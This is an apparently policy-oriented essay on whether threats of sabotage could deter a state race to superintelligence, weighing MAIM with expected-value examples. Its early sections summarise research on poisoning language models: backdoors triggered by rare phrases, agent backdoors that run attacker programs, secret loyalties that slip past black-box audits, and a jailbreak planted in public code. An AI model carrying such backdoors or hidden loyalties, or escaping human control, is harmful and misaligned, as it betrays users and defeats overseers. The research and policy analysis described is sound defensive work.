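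A developer can have all this information and never check it. Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if companies were moving too fast to do so. He adds that some attacks might make a model worse at practical work without lowering its test scores, and that even when scores fall, it may be hard to find out why. A covert attack therefore probably has the best chance of succeeding if it targets a hurried developer and makes its model only modestly less capable. This might delay a rival by weeks or months but is unlikely to end its programme.

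### What the poisoning experiments found

Data poisoning, or corrupting the data a model trains on, has the best experimental evidence of any covert method. Much of a model's early training data comes from the public web, so an attacker may not have to break into the developer's systems.

Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a certain percentage of its training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (a standard measure of model size). In the main comparison, the larger models trained on proportionally more data, as is normal. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to plant a simple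 backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise.

The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data. If success had depended on the percentage of poisoned data, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest.

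The researchers found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. They also found it in fine-tuning, a later stage of training on much less data, with a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. But further clean training gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers also did not test whether backdoors from early training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant.

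In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues studied that question with a more dangerous backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to act as agents that carry out commands on a computer. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the early training data and kept all the later training clean. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

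The backdoor survived. When the signal was part of the user's own request, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts, and the two smaller models did so on 51.9 and 13.1 per cent. On similar tasks without the signal, poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts. They also did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests of ability.

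The 92.7 per cent figure allows 32 attempts, so an agent with only about an 8 per cent chance of issuing the command each time would reach it. That rate is still enough for an attacker who can wait, since a widely used agent makes far more than 32 attempts. When the signal was instead an unusual string that the attacker had to place where the agent would read it, the largest model's figure was only 10.5 per cent.

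The experiment also needed far more than 250 documents. Its dose of 0.1 per cent of the data was about 500,000 documents, judging by the researchers' count for a smaller dose. When they tried the unusual string with only 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter model's figure fell from 20 per cent to 1.4 per cent. These figures are rough because each comes from a single training run, but they suggest that a small, fixed number of documents is enough for a simple trick and not for a reliable attack on a user's computer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also warns that the 250-document result does not prove that so few documents could teach a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) to steal data.

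Neither experiment included a frontier model. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, because the success rate kept rising with model size. Their guess is reasonable, but it extrapolates from 4 billion parameters to models orders of magnitude larger, whose developers often add training stages that the experiment lacked.

Even if the results carry over, they don't show that a state could degrade a frontier model unnoticed. Both teams built backdoors that left the model's ordinary abilities intact. Such a backdoor would give a rival a security problem but wouldn't slow its research. To slow that research, an attacker would have to worsen the model's general performance, which the developer's ordinary tests would start to catch.

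The attacker also has to get the poison into the data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that text posted in public discussion areas of websites is a possible route into training data, and stresses the need to estimate how much of it survives collection and filtering. A developer may discard most of what an attacker posts, and the attacker has no way of checking. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the 72-model experiment, wrote that attackers were already limited mainly by access to the data rather than by the number of examples they could insert. It noted that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer.

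This uncertainty seriously weakens data poisoning as a deterrent. A state that has spread poisoned data across the web doesn't know whether it can damage a rival's models, so it can hardly threaten to do so.

### Backdoors and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne regard simple backdoors as already feasible. As an example from outside the laboratory, they report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code collections that let users get round the safety limits of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. In an earlier essay, Banerjee described a similar weakness in another model, Grok 4, as accidental, and wrote that he knew of no evidence that Pliny had been secretly poisoning public code. It is therefore unclear how much of this was deliberate. But if either account is right, a commercial model has acquired a working backdoor from public text, without anyone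 breaking into the company.

A backdoor would be most valuable to a state in a model that writes software or runs military systems. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence poisoning a popular coding model in 2028 so that it introduces subtle flaws whenever it detects American software. Banerjee doubts that such a broad backdoor would escape notice before release. He thinks a backdoor triggered only by an obscure phrase would be easier to hide, but it would affect only the systems where that phrase appears.

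Suppose testers try a model 10,000 times on tasks typical of its later use. A backdoor that acts once in 1,000 uses will almost certainly act during testing, while one that acts once in a million has about a 1 per cent chance of doing so. The testers would still have to recognise the misbehaviour, which could be difficult if it looked like an ordinary programming mistake. An attacker might still prefer a backdoor triggered by a rare signal if it can place that signal in a few systems it cares about.

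Banerjee suggests that a developer that suspects a backdoor could run all its training data through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, which might reveal both the backdoor and its signal. Banerjee notes that this would be expensive and works only if nobody has altered the stored data. If the developer finds the poisoned data, it can remove that data and retrain from a point before it was used. If the poisoned data was used early in training, that may mean repeating most of the work.

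A secret loyalty would be much more powerful than a backdoor, because the model would look for chances to help the party it secretly serves without waiting for a signal. Banerjee and Aarne think today's models lack the intelligence and situational awareness to do this, but that more capable models may soon have both. They also doubt that poisoning the public web could produce such a precise loyalty. Banerjee says the danger depends on two assumptions, that training can reliably give a model a particular disposition and that others would struggle to prove it is there. He finds both plausible but is fairly uncertain. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained fairly small models to favour a particular politician under narrow conditions. Auditors who could only converse with the models mostly missed the loyalty, while an AI monitor that read the training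 data picked out poisoned examples. Because these models acted only under set conditions, they fall somewhere between a backdoor and the broader loyalty that Banerjee and Aarne describe.

A secretly loyal model might also pass its loyalty on to the models it helps build. That could make secret loyalties valuable to a state that wants to take over a rival's project, but like backdoors, they are poorly suited to deterrence, because threatening to use one would reveal that it exists.

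### Can a developer shield its project in time?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no state could protect a large AI project well enough to rule out sabotage. Putting the data centre deep underground is the obvious defence against missiles, but they estimate that this would push total spending into the several hundreds of billions of dollars and leave less money for chips. Enlarging the site would be prohibitively difficult if the developer later needed ten times as many chips. Burying it also wouldn't prevent the covert methods they describe, since a recruited or blackmailed employee could still tamper with data or weights.

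The opposing view is that developers will close the covert routes with AI's help. A model that is good at finding software flaws can find those in the developer's own systems before an enemy does. AI can also check far more training data and activity records than human staff can, and the project that most alarms its rivals would probably have the best AI for this work. Developers would also tighten security for commercial reasons, because the controls that keep out saboteurs make it harder to steal a valuable model. On this view, missile strikes would eventually be the only way for a rival state to stop the project.

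The evidence on data poisoning gives this view some support. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned data before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. Hu and colleagues point out that a developer can limit the harm from a backdoor without finding it, by running the agent in a sealed-off environment and having software or a person check risky commands before they run.

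But Banerjee and Aarne judge the defences significantly underdeveloped. They recommend securing the computers, auditing the data, examining the models and monitoring them in use. They cite an experiment in which an AI filter failed to remove poisoned examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. Hu and colleagues showed that later training on clean data doesn't reliably remove the poison either. And if a company uses AI to guard its training, an attacker could get in by compromising that AI.

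Several imperfect defences can be strong together. If each of the four stops 60 per cent of attacks and they fail independently, only about 2.6 per cent of attacks get past all of them. A state that made 50 attempts would still have about a 73 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. That figure probably overstates the danger, since each attempt the developer catches should help it stop the next, and many successes would do little damage. However, a foreign agent on the staff could raise the risk by weakening several defences at once.

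Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make a stronger case for physical attack than for covert sabotage. The strikes of 2026 showed that cheap drones can disable expensive sites, and large AI data centres are easy to find and can't move. Dispersing them reduces the loss from any one strike, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can reach many sites, and each extra site adds staff and connections that need guarding. Covert sabotage may be quite effective now against companies that hurry and skip checks, but a developer can improve security in its existing buildings without waiting years for a bunker. As its security improves, an attacker would have to rely more on attacks that everyone can see. If a state waits to use sabotage until a rival's project becomes dangerous, its covert methods may no longer work.

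## Would the threat of sabotage stop a race to superintelligence?

A government that fully expects sabotage may still decide that superintelligence is worth attempting. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025, and researchers have argued since then over whether the threat of sabotage could change that decision. MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering devastating retaliation.

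### The case for MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival could control it. If the rival kept control, it could develop weapons that nobody else could match, an advantage they compare to that of the conquistadors over the Aztecs. If the rival lost control, the superintelligence would be a danger to every country, including the rival's allies. A state that expects either outcome has a strong reason to stop the project.

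In their later defence of the proposal, Hendrycks and Khoja respond to critics who had pointed out that American and Chinese AI were probably only months apart. They argue that a state might pull far ahead in those months if it began an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. They quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". The danger of losing control would also be high during a recursion, because that is when humans would supervise the work least.

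They point out that a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years, as well as exploit the weaknesses of AI projects described earlier. A developer that tried to protect itself against all this would fall behind its competitors.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder, an ordered list of steps from mild to severe:

1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is building and where it is vulnerable.
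2. Covert sabotage, such as quietly spoiling a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Physical strikes on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to assets that have nothing to do with AI.

A state would start with mild measures and escalate only if the rival carried on, so the rival would have several chances to stop before the damage became severe.

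Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney complain that the proposal blurs its factual claim with its advice. A reply posted beneath their essay separates the two fairly well. The factual claim is that states can already watch and cripple one another's largest AI projects, and would want to if a rival were about to gain a huge lead. The advice is to keep it that way. The factual claim could stop being true if developers needed fewer chips in one place or moved them underground. States that value mutual vulnerability might therefore agree to keep their chips at known sites, disclose what the chips are doing and not protect them too well. A state might also impose some of this alone, for example by threatening to sabotage any large underground data centre that a rival starts to build.

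IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* interprets Hendrycks and colleagues as forecasting that countries will forcibly prevent their rivals from racing to superintelligence. That forecast would come true if states spent the next decade attacking one another's data centres, but deterrence would have failed, because a threat that deters rarely has to be carried out.

### When racing pays

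Suppose that superintelligence would be worth V to a state, that the project costs C, and that the state puts the chance of successful sabotage at m. If sabotage ruins the project and does nothing else, racing pays as long as

(1 − m) × V > C

This is the earlier condition for denial, except that V is now the whole prize, before subtracting the cost. If V = 100 and C = 10 (again, invented numbers), the state should race unless it thinks successful sabotage is more than 90 per cent likely.

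An escalation ladder can raise m that high because the project has to survive every step. Suppose covert sabotage has a 0.4 chance of stopping the project, open cyberattacks have a 0.5 chance and physical strikes have a 0.8 chance, all independently. The project's chance of surviving all three is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06, so m is 0.94 and the threat deters the state. If the state is sure its rivals would never launch physical strikes, m is only 0.70 and the state should race.

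Rivals can make up for a lower m by adding a penalty, P, such as sanctions or a blackout. Racing then pays as long as

(1 − m) × V − m × P > C

With a penalty of 50, the state should hold back once m is above 0.60. Sabotage without missiles would now be enough to deter it, provided its rivals really would impose the penalty.

### What does a state lose by halting?

Both calculations assume that a state loses nothing by halting. But a state that halts may watch a rival go on to build superintelligence, and the prospect of that loss is one of the main reasons to race. Let H be the loss the state expects from a rival's success. A state bears this loss if it halts, and also if it races and suffers successful sabotage. It avoids the loss only by winning, assuming that the first success ends the race. Racing then pays as long as

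(1 − m) × (V + H) − m × P > C

If H is 100, the chance of sabotage needed to deter rises from 0.60 to 0.76. Without the penalty it would be 0.95.

This explains the objection from Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr that a state loses about as much by halting as by being sabotaged. In the example, a state that halts loses 100. A state that races and is sabotaged, but not penalized, loses 110 because it also loses the 10 it spent. So a state that halts saves 10 but gives up any chance of winning. MIRI lists seven conditions for deterrence, including a similar requirement that the threatened harm exceed the net gain from the forbidden act. It judges MAIM in its original form unlikely to be effective or stable.

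The loss from halting, H, depends partly on how well the state can sabotage its rival. If it could stop the rival's project four times out of five, H would fall from 100 to 20, and an m of 0.65 would be enough to deter it. Mutual vulnerability can therefore make restraint safer for both sides. RAND has described a game-theory study in which the race may be a prisoner's dilemma, where each country fears that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge. Reliable sabotage on both sides would reduce that fear, but not for a state that can be sabotaged and can't sabotage anyone else.

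Hendrycks and Khoja see two other uses for threats besides forcing a defiant rival to spend on protection. Mild attacks show the rival that worse ones may follow. If it ignores them and refuses to negotiate, other states learn how determined it is and can prepare. These are real benefits, but slowing a project is different from deterring it, and protection could make racing worthwhile again. Suppose a state that loses nothing by halting faces a penalty of 50 and estimates m at 0.70. Racing would leave it 15 worse off on average. Spending another 20 on protection would triple the project's cost, but if that cut m to 0.40, racing would leave the state 10 better off on average, and the threat would not stop it.

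Their better reply is that a state may not have to close its whole AI programme to comply. They want to tie the worst threats to especially dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion, to give a rival a reason to choose safer ones. Suppose the state can keep a slower, permitted programme with a net value of 40. Racing must then be worth more than 40, rather than more than zero, so with the same penalty of 50, an m of only 0.33 is enough to deter the state.

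| What the state faces | Chance of sabotage above which it should hold back |
|---|---|
| Sabotage ruins the project, and halting costs nothing | 0.90 |
| Sabotage also brings a penalty of 50 | 0.60 |
| A penalty of 50, and an expected loss of 100 from a rival's success | 0.76 |
| The same penalty, but the state can usually stop the rival too | 0.65 |
| The same penalty, no loss from a rival's success, and a permitted programme worth 40 | 0.33 |

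A threat against one method therefore looks much more likely to work than a threat against AI development in general. The rival would also need less trust to accept it, since it would keep most of what it has. But a permitted programme may move towards the forbidden one in small steps, and other states may not see it cross the red line.

Fear of losing control would also make a state easier to deter. If a government sees a 10 per cent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control and cause a loss of 300, success is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300, or 60. With a penalty of 50 and no loss from halting, an m of 0.45 is enough to deter it. But if the same government expects to lose 100 from a rival's success, the required m rises back to 0.71. A leader who is quite frightened of superintelligence can therefore still race because he is more frightened of a rival getting it.

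### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

Wildeford and Delaney think nuclear deterrence works because devastating retaliation is almost certain. A state can see missiles coming, knows who fired them, and can expect enough of its own weapons to survive and reach their targets. The weapons stay where they are until somebody launches them, and both sides understand all this in advance. AI sabotage is weaker on nearly every point. It may fail or be hard to trace. A developer can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere, and an advanced AI system might act without anyone having ordered it to. Governments also don't share an understanding of which AI projects would provoke an attack.

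Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics are judging MAIM as if it were a threat to retaliate. They compare it instead with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which aim to break the project before it succeeds. They also note that nuclear deterrence has survived despite departing from its textbook assumptions, and that MAIM would have to last only some years, until states could verify agreements.

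| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through AI |
| Threatened response | Retaliation after the attack | Sabotage before the project succeeds |
| What each side needs | Weapons that survive a first strike | A way to reach the rival's project |
| What happens if the response only partly works | Even a few warheads do terrible damage | The project may recover and finish |
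| How long it has to work | Indefinitely | Until states can verify agreements |

This reply answers some objections, because attribution and the survival of one's own weapons matter less for preemption. As the comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay points out, sabotaging a rival's AI project does not usually stop the rival from sabotaging yours.

But preemption works only if it comes in time. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state which reaches superintelligence before its rivals strike could prevent the strike. A state that can retaliate after a nuclear attack has no such deadline. He also argues that MAIM inverts what kept the nuclear peace in the Cold War, when neither side could disarm the other by striking first. MAIM instead relies on each side being able to strike first against the other's AI.

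### Can a threat of retaliation stop the saboteur?

A state considering sabotage also has to consider how its rival might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney say that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American superintelligence than nuclear war.

Suppose that a rival's success would mean a loss of 100 for the saboteur, and that an attack would prevent it with a probability of 0.7. The attack then has an expected benefit of 70. If retaliation would mean a loss of 1,000, the saboteur should attack only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below 7 per cent. The chance might be that low for a quiet cyberattack, but hardly for a missile strike on American soil. A rival therefore has most reason to doubt threats of the attacks that would raise m most. In the earlier example, removing physical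 strikes lowered m from 0.94 to 0.70.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Mazarr doubts even the missile threat, because he thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Defenders of MAIM think a state might need to disable only the few data centres capable of running the most dangerous project. Mazarr's objection is therefore much weaker if the work can't move to other sites.

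Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the charge that sabotage would be aggression by arguing that the bid for total dominance is the aggressive act and sabotage is self-defence. They concede that governments do not widely see building superintelligence this way, but they expect opinion to change as the danger becomes clear, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. A change of opinion might win a saboteur some sympathy abroad, but it would do less to protect the saboteur from an angry nuclear power that had just lost its most important project.

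They also cite American warnings of nuclear retaliation for destructive cyberattacks as evidence that a vague threat can deter, and so that red lines need not be precise. If they are right, the same kind of warning could protect American AI projects from Chinese sabotage, which would weaken their argument that rivals would be willing to attack.

Wildeford and Delaney note that MAIM works only if China would rather risk war than be dominated and the United States would rather slow its AI development than risk war. Neither can be sure of the other's preference. James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which the side willing to run the higher risk can prevail even if its conventional forces are weaker. A state that fears for its existence might accept more risk than one that merely wants a larger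 lead. But if the leading state believes that slowing down would also endanger its survival, both may keep accepting higher risks.

### Would a rival with superintelligence really be unstoppable?

Fearon doubts that losing the race would put a nuclear-armed state's survival at risk. A country with advanced AI could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying all its enemy's nuclear weapons first or by building an almost perfect defence, and he thinks neither is likely.

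A disarming attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would all have to work as planned, and nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions. An AI system might produce an excellent plan but be unable to reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random, and disconnect more of its command systems from outside networks. A cyberattack would probably disable those systems only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

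Missile defence faces similar problems. A state could overwhelm it with decoys or with missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid it by smuggling a bomb into the country. Fearon mentions Russia's Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, as an example of what states develop when they worry about missile defences. Even enormous economic growth would not let a country safely invade a nuclear power. North Korea has a tiny economy and no realistic hope of winning a conventional war against the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

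If Fearon is right, superintelligence is a smaller prize than Hendrycks and colleagues suppose, and coming second is a smaller loss. Under MAIM, a rival would then be easier to deter, but the threatening state would have much less reason to carry out its threat. Suppose the prize falls from 100 to 30, the penalty is 50, and a state that halts still loses nothing. An m of 0.25 would then deter a state from racing. But if the loss the saboteur wants to prevent also falls to 30, its attack is worth only 21, and it should hold back once it thinks retaliation is more than about 2 per cent likely.

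The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) disagrees with Fearon, noting that military planners have long considered using nuclear weapons to cripple an enemy's nuclear forces. Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) is closer to Fearon and gives MAIM as an example of a heavily hyped view. Fearon's argument seems strong for AI that is merely very good at military planning. It is weaker for full superintelligence, as he recognises by making an exception for AI capable of something like mind control. He also accepts that AI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed until the other side adapts.

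Leaders' beliefs may matter more than who is right. Karl Mueller, whose chapter follows Fearon's, stresses that a state could attack because it wrongly expects its rival to become invincible. A government might find Fearon's reasoning persuasive and still not want to risk the country's security on it.

### What can a threatened state do instead of yielding?

Mueller considers how a state can continue its AI work without being attacked. It can protect its projects, threaten to retaliate, or make an attack seem unnecessary, and he expects most states to combine all three.

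Protection includes shooting down incoming weapons, hiding important sites, strengthening computer security and keeping spare capacity, perhaps in allied countries. It doesn't depend on anyone believing a promise or a threat. But the state pays most of the cost in advance, whether or not an attack comes, and strict security can slow its own research. An attacker can also look for whatever remains unprotected. Mueller argues that making sabotage unlikely to succeed deters it only if attempts are expensive. If each attempt is almost free, a rival has little reason to stop trying, and cyberattacks can be cheap enough for this to matter. A state could go further and attack the rival's means of sabotage first, but that might start the conflict it was trying to avoid.

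Retaliation may cost less to prepare, because the United States and China already maintain large armed forces. But responding to an attack on an AI project by attacking the other side's AI project would often be too weak. A state that is losing the race might gladly accept losing its own project to destroy the leader's, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen. The threatened punishment therefore has to extend beyond AI, and the further it extends, the more a rival may doubt that it would be carried out. Leaders can make the threat more believable by committing to it publicly, but they dislike giving up later options. They may also refuse to carry it out, as American and Russian leaders have done repeatedly in the past decade.

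Wildeford and Delaney describe a more aggressive strategy, in which the United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation, harden its AI projects, and make it difficult for China to tell how far they had progressed. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines, and note that the United States could still win. The commenter who replied to their essay accepts that such a strategy could undermine MAIM and calls it plausible but destabilising. This concession is important because if the leading state can protect itself with threats of its own, mutual vulnerability will last only as long as that state wants it to.

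Reassurance tries to make waiting look better to a rival than attacking. As a warning, Mueller cites Japan in 1941, which chose a disastrous war because its leaders thought their position was becoming desperate. A state ahead in AI could share technology, let others see more of what it is doing, or bring allies into the project in the hope that they would restrain it. It could even deliberately leave its data centres open to attack, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. Mueller doubts this would be easy in the United States, where several private companies own much of the infrastructure and many parts of it have backups. Benefits such as shared technology work best if they continue only while the rival behaves well, since either side can abandon a single grand bargain.

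A state can't get the full benefit of every approach at once. Stronger protection makes it harder to reassure a rival by staying vulnerable, and sharing technology may improve the rival's ability to attack. Mueller suggests starting with measures that help one approach without hurting the others. Spare computing capacity, for instance, costs money but doesn't threaten anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues would be more concerned about it, because rivals may no longer be able to stop a project that has enough spare capacity.

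### Strategies that don't depend on sabotage

Two proposals from RAND researchers would reduce the danger without requiring either side to keep its AI projects exposed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes preparing the United States to survive the arrival of advanced AI however it comes. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of important tasks.) The strategy would make American AI harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter adversaries' AI-enabled military advances. It does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

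In the calculation above, a successful Rideout strategy would lower H, the loss that a state expects if its rival succeeds first. This would weaken both the motive to race and the motive to sabotage, which threats alone can't do. If H falls from 100 to 40 while the penalty stays at 50, the chance of sabotage needed to deter the state falls from 0.76 to 0.68. The effect is modest because the strategy can remove fear as a reason for racing, but the state still wants the prize.

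Mazarr proposes combining mutual restraint with resilience, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and would cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also watch AI developments closely, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its infrastructure and population for AI-assisted attacks and accidents. It would keep the ability to retaliate against anyone who struck first. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem. A promise not to commit covert sabotage would be particularly hard to check.

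He is confident in this approach because he expects superintelligence to arrive through thousands of small advances, spread unevenly across fields, rather than in one leap. A system might become superhuman at programming long before it could predict the course of a war. New drugs and weapons would still need testing and factories. He therefore expects no single moment when a state could seize complete control or when its rival would have to attack or submit.

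Mazarr disagrees with Hendrycks and Khoja mainly about this forecast. If progress is gradual, a state that falls slightly behind has time to respond, and threatening sabotage creates a danger for little benefit. If a recursion can turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, resilience may be far too slow. Mazarr gives good reasons to doubt that a new capability will immediately change the world outside the data centre, but they are less convincing about research inside it, where AI systems may be able to test many improvements to themselves without waiting for factories. He also accepts that leaders who expect a sudden leap may act on that belief even if it is wrong.

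MAIM requires frightened leaders, and Mazarr saw little sign of them in the United States or China when he wrote. American officials and AI executives assumed that the United States was ahead and could stay there. According to most of the reports he considered, Chinese experts did not expect to fall into a profound strategic disadvantage soon, and they cared as much about applying AI widely and releasing open models as about having the most capable system. Mueller likewise thinks Beijing might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then steal what it could and try to make better use of the technology. A Chinese government with that plan would want American projects to keep running, because sabotage could damage something it hoped to copy.

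In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney wrote that governments considered training an AI model normal and firing missiles at a data centre unacceptable, and that MAIM would require both attitudes to change. Those attitudes could change quickly if one country appeared close to a breakthrough. The strikes of 2026 in the Gulf and Russia have weakened the taboo on attacking data centres, but they took place in wars that had started for other reasons, so they provide little evidence about whether a government at peace would treat a training run as grounds for attack.

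## How would a state know when to carry out the threat?

A government that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project has to decide when the rival has gone too far. If it strikes too soon, it punishes a rival that kept to the bargain, but if it waits too long, the rival may already have an AI system that nobody can stop.

Three of the seven conditions for deterrence that MIRI lists concern the red line. The rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, the threatening state must be able to see when the rival crosses it, and both sides must know where it is. A naval blockade meets all three easily. It needs ships, which satellites can see, and every government knows what a blockade is. A fleet also takes time to gather, which gives the threatening state some warning.

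For AI, the main proposed red line is an intelligence recursion. In the MIRI essay, David Abecassis quotes Hendrycks's example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Hendrycks expected this to take months, and thought outsiders could notice and disrupt it. A recursion comes fairly close to meeting the first condition, since Hendrycks and Khoja regard it as the most plausible path to dominance through AI. It is much less certain that outsiders could see one begin.

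### A threshold approached by degrees

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude does, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August. It had not reached AL5 in any area measured.

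On a strict definition, no recursion had begun by August, because humans still supervised all the measured work. But a rival would have good reason to worry about a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months, and the index has no obvious threshold for acting. If the rival chose 50 per cent, it would have to explain why 49 was acceptable. Abecassis warns that a developer could exploit this by "salami slicing", or advancing in steps too small for any one to justify an attack.

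An outsider can't easily check the index either. Anthropic built it from internal records, such as messages between staff, and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI judge AI's work is risky. A developer threatened with sabotage would also have a reason to publish a low number.

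The best later evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up, an estimate that was also very uncertain, but found that AI mostly assisted human researchers and seldom worked alone.

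Anthropic invited METR in and gave it far better access than a foreign spy service could expect. Even so, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence it couldn't publish had several plausible interpretations. If investigators with that access can't tell a 1.3x speed-up from a 3x one, a rival government should not expect to know when a project has passed 2x.

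A threshold written down in advance still has to be interpreted. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed a line of "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, promised a separate report on where the company stood against that policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

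### What an outside intelligence service can see

A foreign service would have to piece together a judgement from indirect evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | How much computing power a project could use | Who controls the chips and what they are running |
| Power use | How hard a site is working | Whether it is training a model, serving customers or automating research |
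| Staff | Who has joined a project, and what they believe about it | How much of the research AI really does |
| Stolen documents | Plans and internal test results | Whether they are genuine, current and correctly understood |
| Published models | What the developer could do when it made them | What it has built since |

Chips are the easiest to track. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, explains in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues that few companies make the best ones, and that large data centres need visible construction and a lot of electricity. But he says that knowing where every chip is would not be enough, because a country can run a data centre on another country's soil, the same chips can do very different work, and better methods can get more out of the same hardware.

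Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that a state could misjudge a rival's progress toward superintelligence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a strong model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. An intelligence service that only counted chips would have underrated it. Arnold wants intelligence services to watch also for new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data, none of which a satellite can photograph. A state could also overestimate its rival. In Arnold's example, American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and conclude that it is racing to superintelligence.

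People inside a project can mislead an intelligence service without meaning to. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR found a twofold speed-up, but a spy who had recruited one of those employees might have reported a twelvefold one.

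Released models are reliable evidence, but states see them late. The technical document for Haiku 5.5, a released model, gives the speed-up at Anthropic as 1.7 times. METR's figure, which includes unreleased models, is 1.9 times. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks someone looking only at public models could argue that there had been one jump and no general acceleration. He quotes Peter Wildeford, who similarly thinks the acceleration is visible only when internal models are counted.

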